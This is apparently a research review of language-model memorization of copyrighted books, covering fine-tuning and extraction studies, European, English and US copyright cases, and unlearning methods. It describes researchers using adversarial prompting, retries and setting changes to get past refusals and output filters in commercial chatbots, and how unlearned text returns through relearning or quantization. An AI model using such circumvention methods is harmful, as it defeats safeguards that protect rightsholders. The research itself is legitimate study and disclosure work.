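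The table supports the conclusion that most of the coverage comes from short generic matches, although Liu and colleagues cite its 5.6% figure as evidence against this. If 5.6% of the covered words lie in long runs and coverage averages 48.54%, those runs make up only about 3% of a typical book. They make up far more of a few books, including 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* for GPT-4o.

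### How much coverage would appear without memorization

To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues compared 30 of the books with unrelated books and found an average bmc@5 of 0.90%. When they compared the same 30 books with text the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books, the average was 11.10%.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o matched about 7% of a book on average across those 30 books when working from the correct summaries. The fine-tuned models therefore matched more than the original GPT-4o did, even when they were writing about the wrong plot. Some of the increase must come from a change in style, since the aligned model wrote ornate prose full of phrases that few novelists use.

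Even 11.10% is probably too low an estimate of chance overlap in the main experiment. A summary of the correct excerpt gives the model the characters, the setting and the order of events, and contains on average 57% of the excerpt's proper nouns. A good writer with that information would match more of the book's phrases by chance than one writing about a different story. The model also has many chances to match them, because it generates 100 responses for every excerpt.

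A. Feder Cooper's critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, concludes that the coverage figures are not a valid measure of memorization. Cooper, who also worked on Nasr and colleagues' experiments, objects that the five-word minimum for a match is far below the usual standard of about 37 words, that the summaries may leak wording, and that the study lacks the negative controls needed to measure false positives. The program also splits contractions, so "don't" counts as two words. If a matching phrase occurs six times in a book, one response containing it counts as covering all six places.

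The most useful missing control would be a set of novels the models could not have seen, such as unpublished manuscripts, put through the same summary and generation process. If these novels also scored 40%, most of the reported coverage would not be evidence of memorization. A score of 12% would make the reported figures much more convincing, even though each match is short.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the summaries caused the copying. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they compared the summary's similarity to the excerpt with the length of the longest run the model copied. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that leaked wording does not explain the long runs, but it does not rule out leaked wording as the cause of the five-word matches, because the test used only the longest match for each excerpt.

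The long runs are also convincing evidence of memorization because they often came from a part of the book that the prompt had not summarized. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In one case, DeepSeek received a summary of the butler's debate about dignity in *The Remains of the Day*. It began with a loose version of that scene, then reproduced a long passage on the same theme from a later excerpt, whose wording the summary could not have supplied.

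Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text. The dispute is about how much of each book the models reproduced. The long runs show that fine-tuning released substantial parts of some popular books, but the claim that models reproduced "up to 85-90%" depends on a measure that cannot distinguish memorized phrases from guessed ones.

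Coverage scores for the three companies' models rose and fell together from book to book, with correlations of at least 0.90, and the models tended to cover the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. That probably explains the long runs of matching words, but all three models also worked from the same summaries and would tend to guess the same common phrases.

Liu and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They do not appear to have published a reply to the critique, which came out in September. No one seems to have independently replicated the work on models released in 2026.

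### Which training text releases a book

The effect did not depend on Murakami. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, coverage differed from the Murakami results by about 3% on average. The lengths of the longest runs varied more, by 15 to 21%.

They then fine-tuned on two kinds of text that raise no copyright concerns and measured how much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* came back. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's books. A set of 5,736 machine-written stories, attributed to an invented author called Joann Barrera, raised coverage only slightly and brought back almost no long runs of the novel's text. Both sets trained the model to expand a summary into a story, so learning that task is not enough to bring a book back.

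Liu and colleagues think the difference is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, while the synthetic stories were not. In their view, training a model to reproduce text it has already memorized makes other memorized text easier to reach. Nasr and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on memorized strings released about four times as much text as fine-tuning it on ordinary documents.

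But the synthetic stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style, and a model trained on them may move away from literary prose in general, including Atwood's. New novels by human authors would be literary but absent from pretraining, so training on them would separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only one test book.

Whichever explanation is right, failing to recover text from a model does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it. A tester who had fine-tuned only on the synthetic stories might have concluded that the models had memorized very little of *The Handmaid's Tale*. After training on Murakami, however, GPT-4o copied 551 separate runs of more than 20 words from the novel, the longest being 425 words.

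### Llama 3.1 405B before and after alignment

GPT-4o and Gemini have no public base versions, so Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to compare the stages of training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | bmc@5 |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model after fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model reproduced stretches of up to 2,680 words, so it had memorized large parts of some books. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to roughly the level the GPT-4o experiments would suggest for a model that copied nothing. Fine-tuning on a different author's work then restored much of that coverage. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment hides memorized text rather than removing it.

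The highest restored scores support the claim of memorization, but the lowest are harder to interpret. GPT-4o reached 47% on *The Client* without any long run of matching text, and the lowest score here is only slightly higher, at 49.7%. A change in writing style could therefore account for part of the recovery on some books. Two French novels in the test set showed the same pattern, even though all the fine-tuning text was in English. They are better evidence of memorization, because training on English prose offers little help in guessing French phrases.

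The highest restored score is still nearly 12 points below the base model's best. As with Llama 2, instruction tuning may have erased some of the text, or fine-tuning may not have made all of it accessible again. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on their Gutenberg samples. Doing the same with Murakami would show how much the fine-tuning itself changes the score. Comparing long runs passage by passage would then show which parts of a book did not return.

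## Books copied out by commercial systems, and the copyright cases

Most people use chatbots without fine-tuning them. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 would still copy out a book when used this way. They used the companies' ordinary programming interfaces, so they could not see token probabilities or switch off the safeguards.

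### Asking for a book from its opening

The researchers gave each system a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue the text word for word. If the reply roughly matched the next few words of the book, they kept asking for more until they received a refusal or a statement that the book had ended, or reached a limit on requests. They supplied only that first piece, so any further text from the book had to come from the model.

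Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with this plain request. The other two refused, so the researchers used adversarial prompting, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. For one *Harry Potter* book, GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude. The researchers also adjusted each system's settings, partly to avoid its output filters.

The researchers tested thirteen books, eleven of them still under copyright in the United States. They chose most of them because earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary books.

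### Near-verbatim recall

Ahmed and colleagues scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a system reproduces in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. A program calculates it as follows:

1. It finds runs of words that the book and the output share.
2. It joins neighboring runs if at most two words separate them and the gap is about as long in both texts. It then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
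3. It joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It counts the matching words that are left, without the gaps, and divides by the number of words in the book.

If m is the number of matching words and |B| is the length of the book, near-verbatim recall is m/|B|.

Suppose a system copies 150 words but changes every tenth one. No run of matching words is longer than nine, so a filter that looks for ten identical words in a row would miss the copy. The program joins the runs and counts 135 words. It would not count a perfect copy of the two sentences about the Orrin Sound ferry, because together they have only 63 words. The 100-word minimum makes this measure much stricter than the coverage score that Liu and colleagues used, which counts matches of five words. The measure also misses some real copying, such as passages that appear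 out of order.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Complied with a plain request | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | yes | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

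Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments yielded 10% or less. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words.

Chance cannot explain passages of this length. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training data for all four models had been collected, and no system could continue even its opening. That left no long output to score, so the control did not test the scoring. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* is a better test of it. The model retold a scene with the right characters and events but in different words, and the retelling scored zero.

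Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the systems. Each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one, and the settings differed between systems. Changing the settings alone greatly changed Gemini's score for *Harry Potter*. The results therefore do not show that Claude had memorized more than Gemini, or that GPT-4.1's safeguards were the best.

The researchers told the companies about their findings on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models in its chat service. The method still worked on some of the systems on December 9.

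### What GPT-4.1's 4% can show

All the text that GPT-4.1 copied in the main experiment came from the first chapter. The model then wrote "That is the end of Chapter One" and refused to continue, so the 4.0% figure largely reflects where it stopped.

To see what the refusal had concealed, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the procedure for each book, giving GPT-4.1 the first sentence of every chapter. They retried when it refused, because it sometimes answered a request it had earlier refused. This recovered more text, although the weights had presumably not changed. The new prompts included more of each book, but a chapter's first sentence does not contain the wording of the rest.

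The 4.0% is therefore a lower bound. GPT-4.1 had memorized at least about 3,200 words of the book, and the other 96% may or may not have been in its weights. With *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 answered several requests to continue without copying any passage long enough to count, so refusals cannot fully explain the absence of such passages. The model may never have memorized the novel's opening, or alignment training may have made it more likely to retell the text than recite it.

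Testing GPT-4.1's base model could help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has not released it. The long passages that GPT-4o produced after fine-tuning are only indirect evidence about GPT-4.1.

### Why the law distinguishes stored text from blocked text

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, subject to exceptions. A company that runs a chatbot might infringe this right if the chatbot shows users a protected passage, or if the model's weights count as a copy. An output filter can prevent the first kind of infringement but not the second.

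The orders a court can make also depend on whether the model itself is an infringing copy or only its output infringes. If only the output infringes, a company could comply by improving its filter. Otherwise, it may have to remove the work from the weights, retrain the model or stop using it. US law also allows courts to impound and dispose of infringing articles.

According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies" of their training material. It described models as long strings of numbers that software interprets. Google told the same office that a model contains no copy of its training data, whether text, images or other formats.

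These statements are right that a model has no separate file for each book. But an ordinary digital book is also stored as numbers that software interprets, so this description does not settle whether a model contains a copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced more than three quarters of a *Harry Potter* book from a short opening, and nearly all of that text must have come from its weights.

A. Feder Cooper, one of Ahmed's co-authors, and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. On their view, weights stored on a disk meet this definition if someone can get the work out of them, whether or not a user ever does.

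The main objection is that weights produce nothing without a prompt, and a detailed enough prompt can make a model write almost anything. If the user supplies the wording piece by piece, the output is not evidence that the model had memorized it. The argument therefore works only for text the model produces that was not in the prompt, which is also what researchers require when they test for memorization.

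Even if a model is a copy, it may be a lawful one. Cooper and Grimmelmann leave the legal consequences of the technical facts to lawyers and judges, and legislators could change the law in either direction. Ahmed and colleagues add that none of these decisions can change whether a model has memorized a book.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has accepted the argument that memorized text in a model is a copy. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

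Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, with web search turned off. For some tests, they used a version of ChatGPT they had set up as an expert on lyrics. The answers were altered but recognizable versions of the lyrics.

OpenAI's strongest argument was that nobody could point to the lyrics in the model. It said that with every earlier technology, one could identify the specific data that embodied the work, even if the data were in fragments. OpenAI argued that a model's parameters instead reflect the training data as a whole, and that the model computes the probability of a particular sequence of words only when it processes a prompt.

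The court replied that a copy does not need to occupy an identifiable place. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which is legally a copy of a song even though compression discards some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information. The court found it enough that the model could generate likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics, so it did not need to decide exactly how memorization works.

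OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user can do this, it gave ChatGPT a puzzle with 13 questions, such as what six times six is and what lies between sunrise and sunset. Strung together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because the puzzle's clues had supplied the wording, while GEMA had supplied little more than a title. The court also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

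The evidence was weaker on how much of each song the model had memorized. The court found that the model had absorbed the lyrics completely, but the outputs contained changes, and OpenAI described nearly all of them as hallucinations (false or invented text). Altered lyrics are good evidence that a model has memorized part of a song, but they don't prove that it has memorized every line. This may not affect the result, because the court's order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

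The court held that a copy exists even if retrieving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. On this reasoning, a refusal or an output filter would not remedy the infringement in the weights.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. It argued that lawmakers wanted to allow AI training and must therefore have meant to allow any copies that training leaves in a model. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the model, because they serve no further analysis. The court added that the exception does not permit developers to train on protected works if they cannot prevent memorization. This would put the risk of imperfect technology on developers, which the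 court considered fair because they create that risk.

The court issued separate orders against copying the lyrics in the models and against reproducing them in outputs, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI had warned that an order against copies in the model would force it to shut down its service in Germany. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's note from August, still describes the case as under appeal.

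### Songs stored in Suno

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose AI system generates music. It ordered Suno not to store five songs and the chorus of a sixth as parameters of a model in Germany (LG München I, 2026). *GEMA v Suno*, a summary by another law firm, Bristows, reports that the court found the songs were memorized in models on German servers and held that storing them there was itself an infringement.

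GEMA gave Suno's system the original lyrics, the title and a musical style for each song, but no melody, harmony or rhythm, so only the music in the output could be evidence of memorization. GEMA entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each song and, by its own account, chose the output that showed the copying most clearly. Repeated attempts are a reasonable way to test whether a model can reproduce a song, but the selected recordings do not show how often an ordinary user would get a copy.

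GEMA also argued that the safeguards Suno said it had introduced could prevent copied output but did not address what the model had memorized.

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled in *Like Company v. Google*, a case about a chatbot's use of a news publisher's articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the court suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Liability for responses would give developers a reason to install better filters, but would not by itself require them to remove anything from a model.

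### Getty Images v. Stability AI

An English court reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures from text. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the model. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

Getty still argued that Stability AI was liable for bringing an infringing article into the country. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it had to prove three things:

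- Stability AI had imported the model into the United Kingdom or dealt in it there.
- The model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy".
- Stability AI knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

In November 2025, High Court judge Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

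The judgment supports the developers' position, but it conflicts less with the Munich ruling than it seems to. The Munich court compared outputs with particular lyrics and concluded that the model contained them. Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy, for instance because making it involved infringement, so its argument does not depend on finding a photograph in the weights. The English finding also concerns one image model and Getty's works, so it is not evidence that language models have memorized no books.

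Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A victory for Getty might have limited effect. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the United Kingdom. People who use the web version send requests to servers abroad, so a company might avoid liability by keeping its weights there. Location also mattered in the Munich cases, where OpenAI ran some of its servers in Germany and Suno's model was on servers there.

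### Fair use and guardrails in the United States

The American cases have mainly concerned fair use, a defense that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the use is transformative (whether it adds a new purpose or meaning) and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, federal judges in California ruled in two lawsuits brought by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training a language model can be fair use, with limits.

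Ahmed and colleagues report that both judges noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could output substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books. This leaves open whether the weights contained that text. Other researchers have since reproduced whole books from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Such results would not necessarily have helped these plaintiffs, because memorization varies greatly between books and each plaintiff needs evidence about their own work.

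The US Copyright Office also gave weight to outputs in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. In its view, effective guardrails against infringing output favor fair use. Guardrails can thus help a developer in the United States even if they leave memorized text in place, but under the Munich court's reasoning, they would not excuse the copy in the model.

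How effective the guardrails must be is disputed. Developers can argue that no safeguard is perfect and that the law should require only reasonable efforts. They can also point out that extracting a *Harry Potter* book from Claude took adversarial prompting and about $120, which makes it an impractical way to pirate a novel. Liu and colleagues cite the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that training is likely to be fair use when the finished model does not directly generate competing content.

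Rightsholders can answer that Gemini and Grok reproduced text without adversarial prompting, and that the copy extracted from Gemini cost only $2.44. Liu and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning results undermine the recent fair use rulings, because the judges relied on measures to prevent copying. That argument is strongest against companies that sell fine-tuning to customers and weaker against a chatbot that users cannot retrain, unless the court is asking what the weights contain.

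Guardrails also affect what plaintiffs can prove. GEMA won with a few simple questions because ChatGPT answered them. If it had refused, GEMA would have needed either access to the model or adversarial prompting, which would have let OpenAI object that the user provoked the copying. A developer with good safeguards may therefore face less evidence of memorization even if its model has memorized no less text. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues listed *The New York Times v. Microsoft* and *Concord v. Anthropic* among the lawsuits that raise the question of whether memorized text in a model is itself an infringing copy.

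## Unlearning methods and the traces they leave

A developer who has to remove a book from a model could retrain the model without the book, but this is expensive. Most unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model on the text to be forgotten, with an objective that makes the text less probable.

### Gradient ascent

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

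Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all tokens in a passage. The loss is low when the model gives each actual next token a high probability. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed reversing the sign of this objective for the passages to be forgotten. Each training step then increases the loss on those passages, so the method is called gradient ascent.

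Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible token. If the correct token has probability p, gradient ascent pushes its score down with a strength of 1 − p. The push is only 0.02 for a memorized token with a probability of 98%, and it approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped producing, which also damages its predictions on other text that depends on the same weights.

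Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used perplexity to measure the damage from unlearning. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token. Gradient ascent on texts about biological and cyber weapons increased Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on that subject by a factor of about 10⁷². Its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose about a thousandfold, which is enough to ruin a model.

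To limit such damage, developers usually add a second term and minimize

L_forget + λ L_retain

L_retain measures performance on text that the model should keep, and λ sets its weight. L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on that text, and combining this with gradient ascent is called gradient difference. It can also penalize KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

### Negative preference optimization

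*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the first term so that the push fades. The method, NPO, comes from a kind of preference training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. NPO treats the passage to be forgotten as a rejected response and omits the preferred one. Its loss, averaged over all such passages, is

L_NPO = (2/β) ln(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives passage y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before unlearning. The loss can't fall below zero, so the model gains little by making an improbable passage even less probable.

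Differentiating the loss shows how this works. Each step of NPO is a step of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and w are both 1, so the two methods are identical. As the passage becomes less probable, w shrinks toward zero at a rate set by the constant β. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a β of 0.9. At that value, the push has fallen to 0.4% of its original strength by the time the passage is a thousandth as probable as before, compared with 67% when β is 0.1.

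NPO may still need the second term. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both methods without that term on a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels. Both resulting models scored zero on questions about related material they were supposed to keep.

### Why a less probable passage may still be there

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a large fall in one of them makes the whole passage improbable. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in the second sentence of the ferry story a probability of 98%, which gives the sentence a probability of 36%. If unlearning reduces the probability of the first word, "Nobody", to one in a million and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the sentence becomes about a million times less probable. With β at 0.9, NPO would by then have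 almost stopped. But a user who typed "Nobody on the quay" would still be likely to get the rest of the sentence about the missing captain.

Both methods train on every token, so a real case would be less extreme. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless identifies a similar weakness. These objectives make each token less probable given the ones before it, but do not remove the associations between different parts of the text. If later training restores one part, the rest may follow.

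Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on lists of common first names until it had memorized them. In some lists, the pair "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly. They then unlearned those lists until the model never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the new training text did not contain "Mark". If the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 tests after 17 steps of this training. With three repetitions the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero.

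The training text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of women's names did so in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

### A Harry Potter excerpt comes back

Hu and colleagues also tested real prose. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a short excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until the model had memorized it, and then unlearned the excerpt. For the relearning step, they had GPT-4 write general facts about Harry Potter, Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and checked that these contained no text from the excerpt.

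The test used 15 passages of 80 words, and the model had to complete each one from its first half. After unlearning, its completions shared much less wording with the novel. Training on the character facts restored much of the overlap, especially after gradient ascent and NPO, and some completions reproduced the novel word for word. Facts about Harry's birthday and friends could not have supplied that wording, so the weights must still have held it.

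With only 15 passages from one excerpt, the experiment shows that such recovery can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Hu and colleagues had less success in some of their other tests. Missing names became harder to recover as unlearning continued. They also tested RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of unwanted text at a chosen layer. After RMU, fine-tuning easily restored answers to multiple-choice questions, but the researchers could not get the model to complete sentences again.

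### Does this apply to pretraining text?

The excerpt was a convenient test because the researchers knew the model had memorized it. But a copyright holder usually wants a developer to remove text the model learned in pretraining, perhaps from many copies mixed with other data. Llama 2 may have seen the novel in pretraining too, so the experiment cannot show which round of training the recovered wording came from.

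Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, compared the two kinds of learning, though with facts instead of passages. They chose facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After unlearning all of them in Llama 3 8B, they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on 157 others. Retraining could not have taught the model those 157 answers, so if its accuracy on them recovered, unlearning must have hidden them.

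For facts from pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can guess some answers on a multiple-choice test, but most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

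The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had fine-tuned into the model. RMU still left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Hardly any of that was real recovery, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse.

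If passages behave like these facts, Hu and colleagues' experiment was an easy case for unlearning, and text from pretraining would be harder to remove. This extrapolation is plausible, but the comparison used only one set of fine-tuned facts. Choosing the right year from a short list is also much easier than writing 50 tokens in the right order, so a model could keep enough information to do the first but not the second.

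Deeb and Roger's test can also miss hidden information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays but still give other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

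### Sentences with the same form

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that text on a related subject is best at bringing back forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more. In an earlier benchmark where closely related text had seemed to work best, they found that the related datasets were also larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

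Their main experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A version of Llama 2 7B had learned all of them, and the researchers made it unlearn ten authors. They then tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data:

- Questions on the same subject asked about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, occupations and so on, but never asked for a name.
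- Questions with the same form asked for the full names of other authors.

Training on questions with the same form consistently recovered more names than training on questions on the same subject. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with the same form brought names back after a few training steps. The questions on the same subject, which asked about birthplaces, recovered none, even though they contained the missing names. For example, "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" gives the author's name, but training on it did not help the model produce that name when asked who was born in Kuwait City.

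The paper measures similarity of form by counting character edits between sentences, a crude stand-in for syntax. It also tests names that the model learned through fine-tuning, not long passages. The finding might help explain why, in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Virginia Woolf's novels led a model to reproduce text from *The Handmaid's Tale* but machine-written stories did not. It does not easily explain how a list of character facts led a model to reproduce prose from *Harry Potter*.

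Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest rewriting the material to be forgotten in many forms before unlearning it. In their tests, this made the material harder to recover and did less damage to the model. The method suits facts better than memorized text, because a question can be reworded without changing its answer, such as an author's name, but rewording a paragraph from a novel removes the wording that the model is supposed to forget.

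### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside models for the reason that forgotten facts return so easily. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to an answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's output and P is the probability of the answer. The derivative ∂P/∂h gives the change in P for a small increase in h. A positive A means that the neuron makes the answer more probable, and a negative A means that it makes the answer less probable.

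Suppose some neurons add 6 points to the score of the correct answer. Unlearning could reduce their contribution to zero, or it could leave those neurons unchanged and train others to subtract 6. The model's output would be the same either way, but in the second case, any later training that weakened the suppressing neurons would bring the answer back.

Yang and colleagues found mostly the second pattern when they made models forget facts about celebrities. The neurons' negative contributions grew more than their positive ones shrank. The researchers' measure is an approximation because it describes the effect of small changes around a neuron's current output, not where the model stores a fact.

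The researchers therefore also tried to prevent the suppression. Their method penalizes changes to negative contributions during unlearning, so the model reduces the positive ones instead. The table shows how many forgotten facts Llama 3.2 3B recovered after being retrained on either some of those facts or 1,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it only on facts absent from the retraining data.

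| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% of the facts | Retrained on 30% of the facts | Retrained on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

The penalty greatly reduced recovery compared with gradient difference, the method it builds on, which supports the idea that suppressing neurons cause the weakness. The remaining 13–15% may not be real recovery. Unlearning stopped when accuracy fell to 33%, about the level of chance, and the recovery test counted only the questions the model got wrong at that point. After retraining, the model could guess some of those correctly by luck. The same objection applies to most of the last column, but not to the 68% or 73% for gradient ascent.

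### Undoing unlearning by rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in a model with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang and colleagues found that it often reversed unlearning. Quantization involves no new training text, so anything that returns afterward must already have been in the weights.

In their simplest version, the program rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

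Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value in a group of weights. If that value is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to different values, so the change survives.

Most weight changes in unlearning are small because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. Common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B's pretraining used up to 0.0003. A small change survives rounding only if it moves the weight across a boundary between two rounding steps.

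In one test, Zhang and colleagues measured how much text a model reproduced verbatim from the Harry Potter novels, on which it had been trained. They gave it the openings of passages and scored its continuations by their overlap with the originals (ROUGE, on a scale of 0 to 100).

| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
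| Gradient ascent, with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |

(Another table in the paper gives somewhat higher unrounded scores for the last three unlearned models, but the same scores at 4 bits.)

At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models regained most of the overlap with J. K. Rowling's novels that the original model had at the same precision. The fourth, which combined gradient ascent with training on retained text, ended up only slightly above the model trained without the novels. That model did not show the same high overlap at 4 bits, so rounding alone does not produce it. ROUGE does not show how long the copied passages were, but scores of 66 to 76 are far above what general knowledge of the books would produce.

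Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods that protected their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge, and that this rose to 83% when the models were quantized to 4 bits. Their wider tests also include questions about the books and BBC news articles, so these averages do not measure verbatim text alone.

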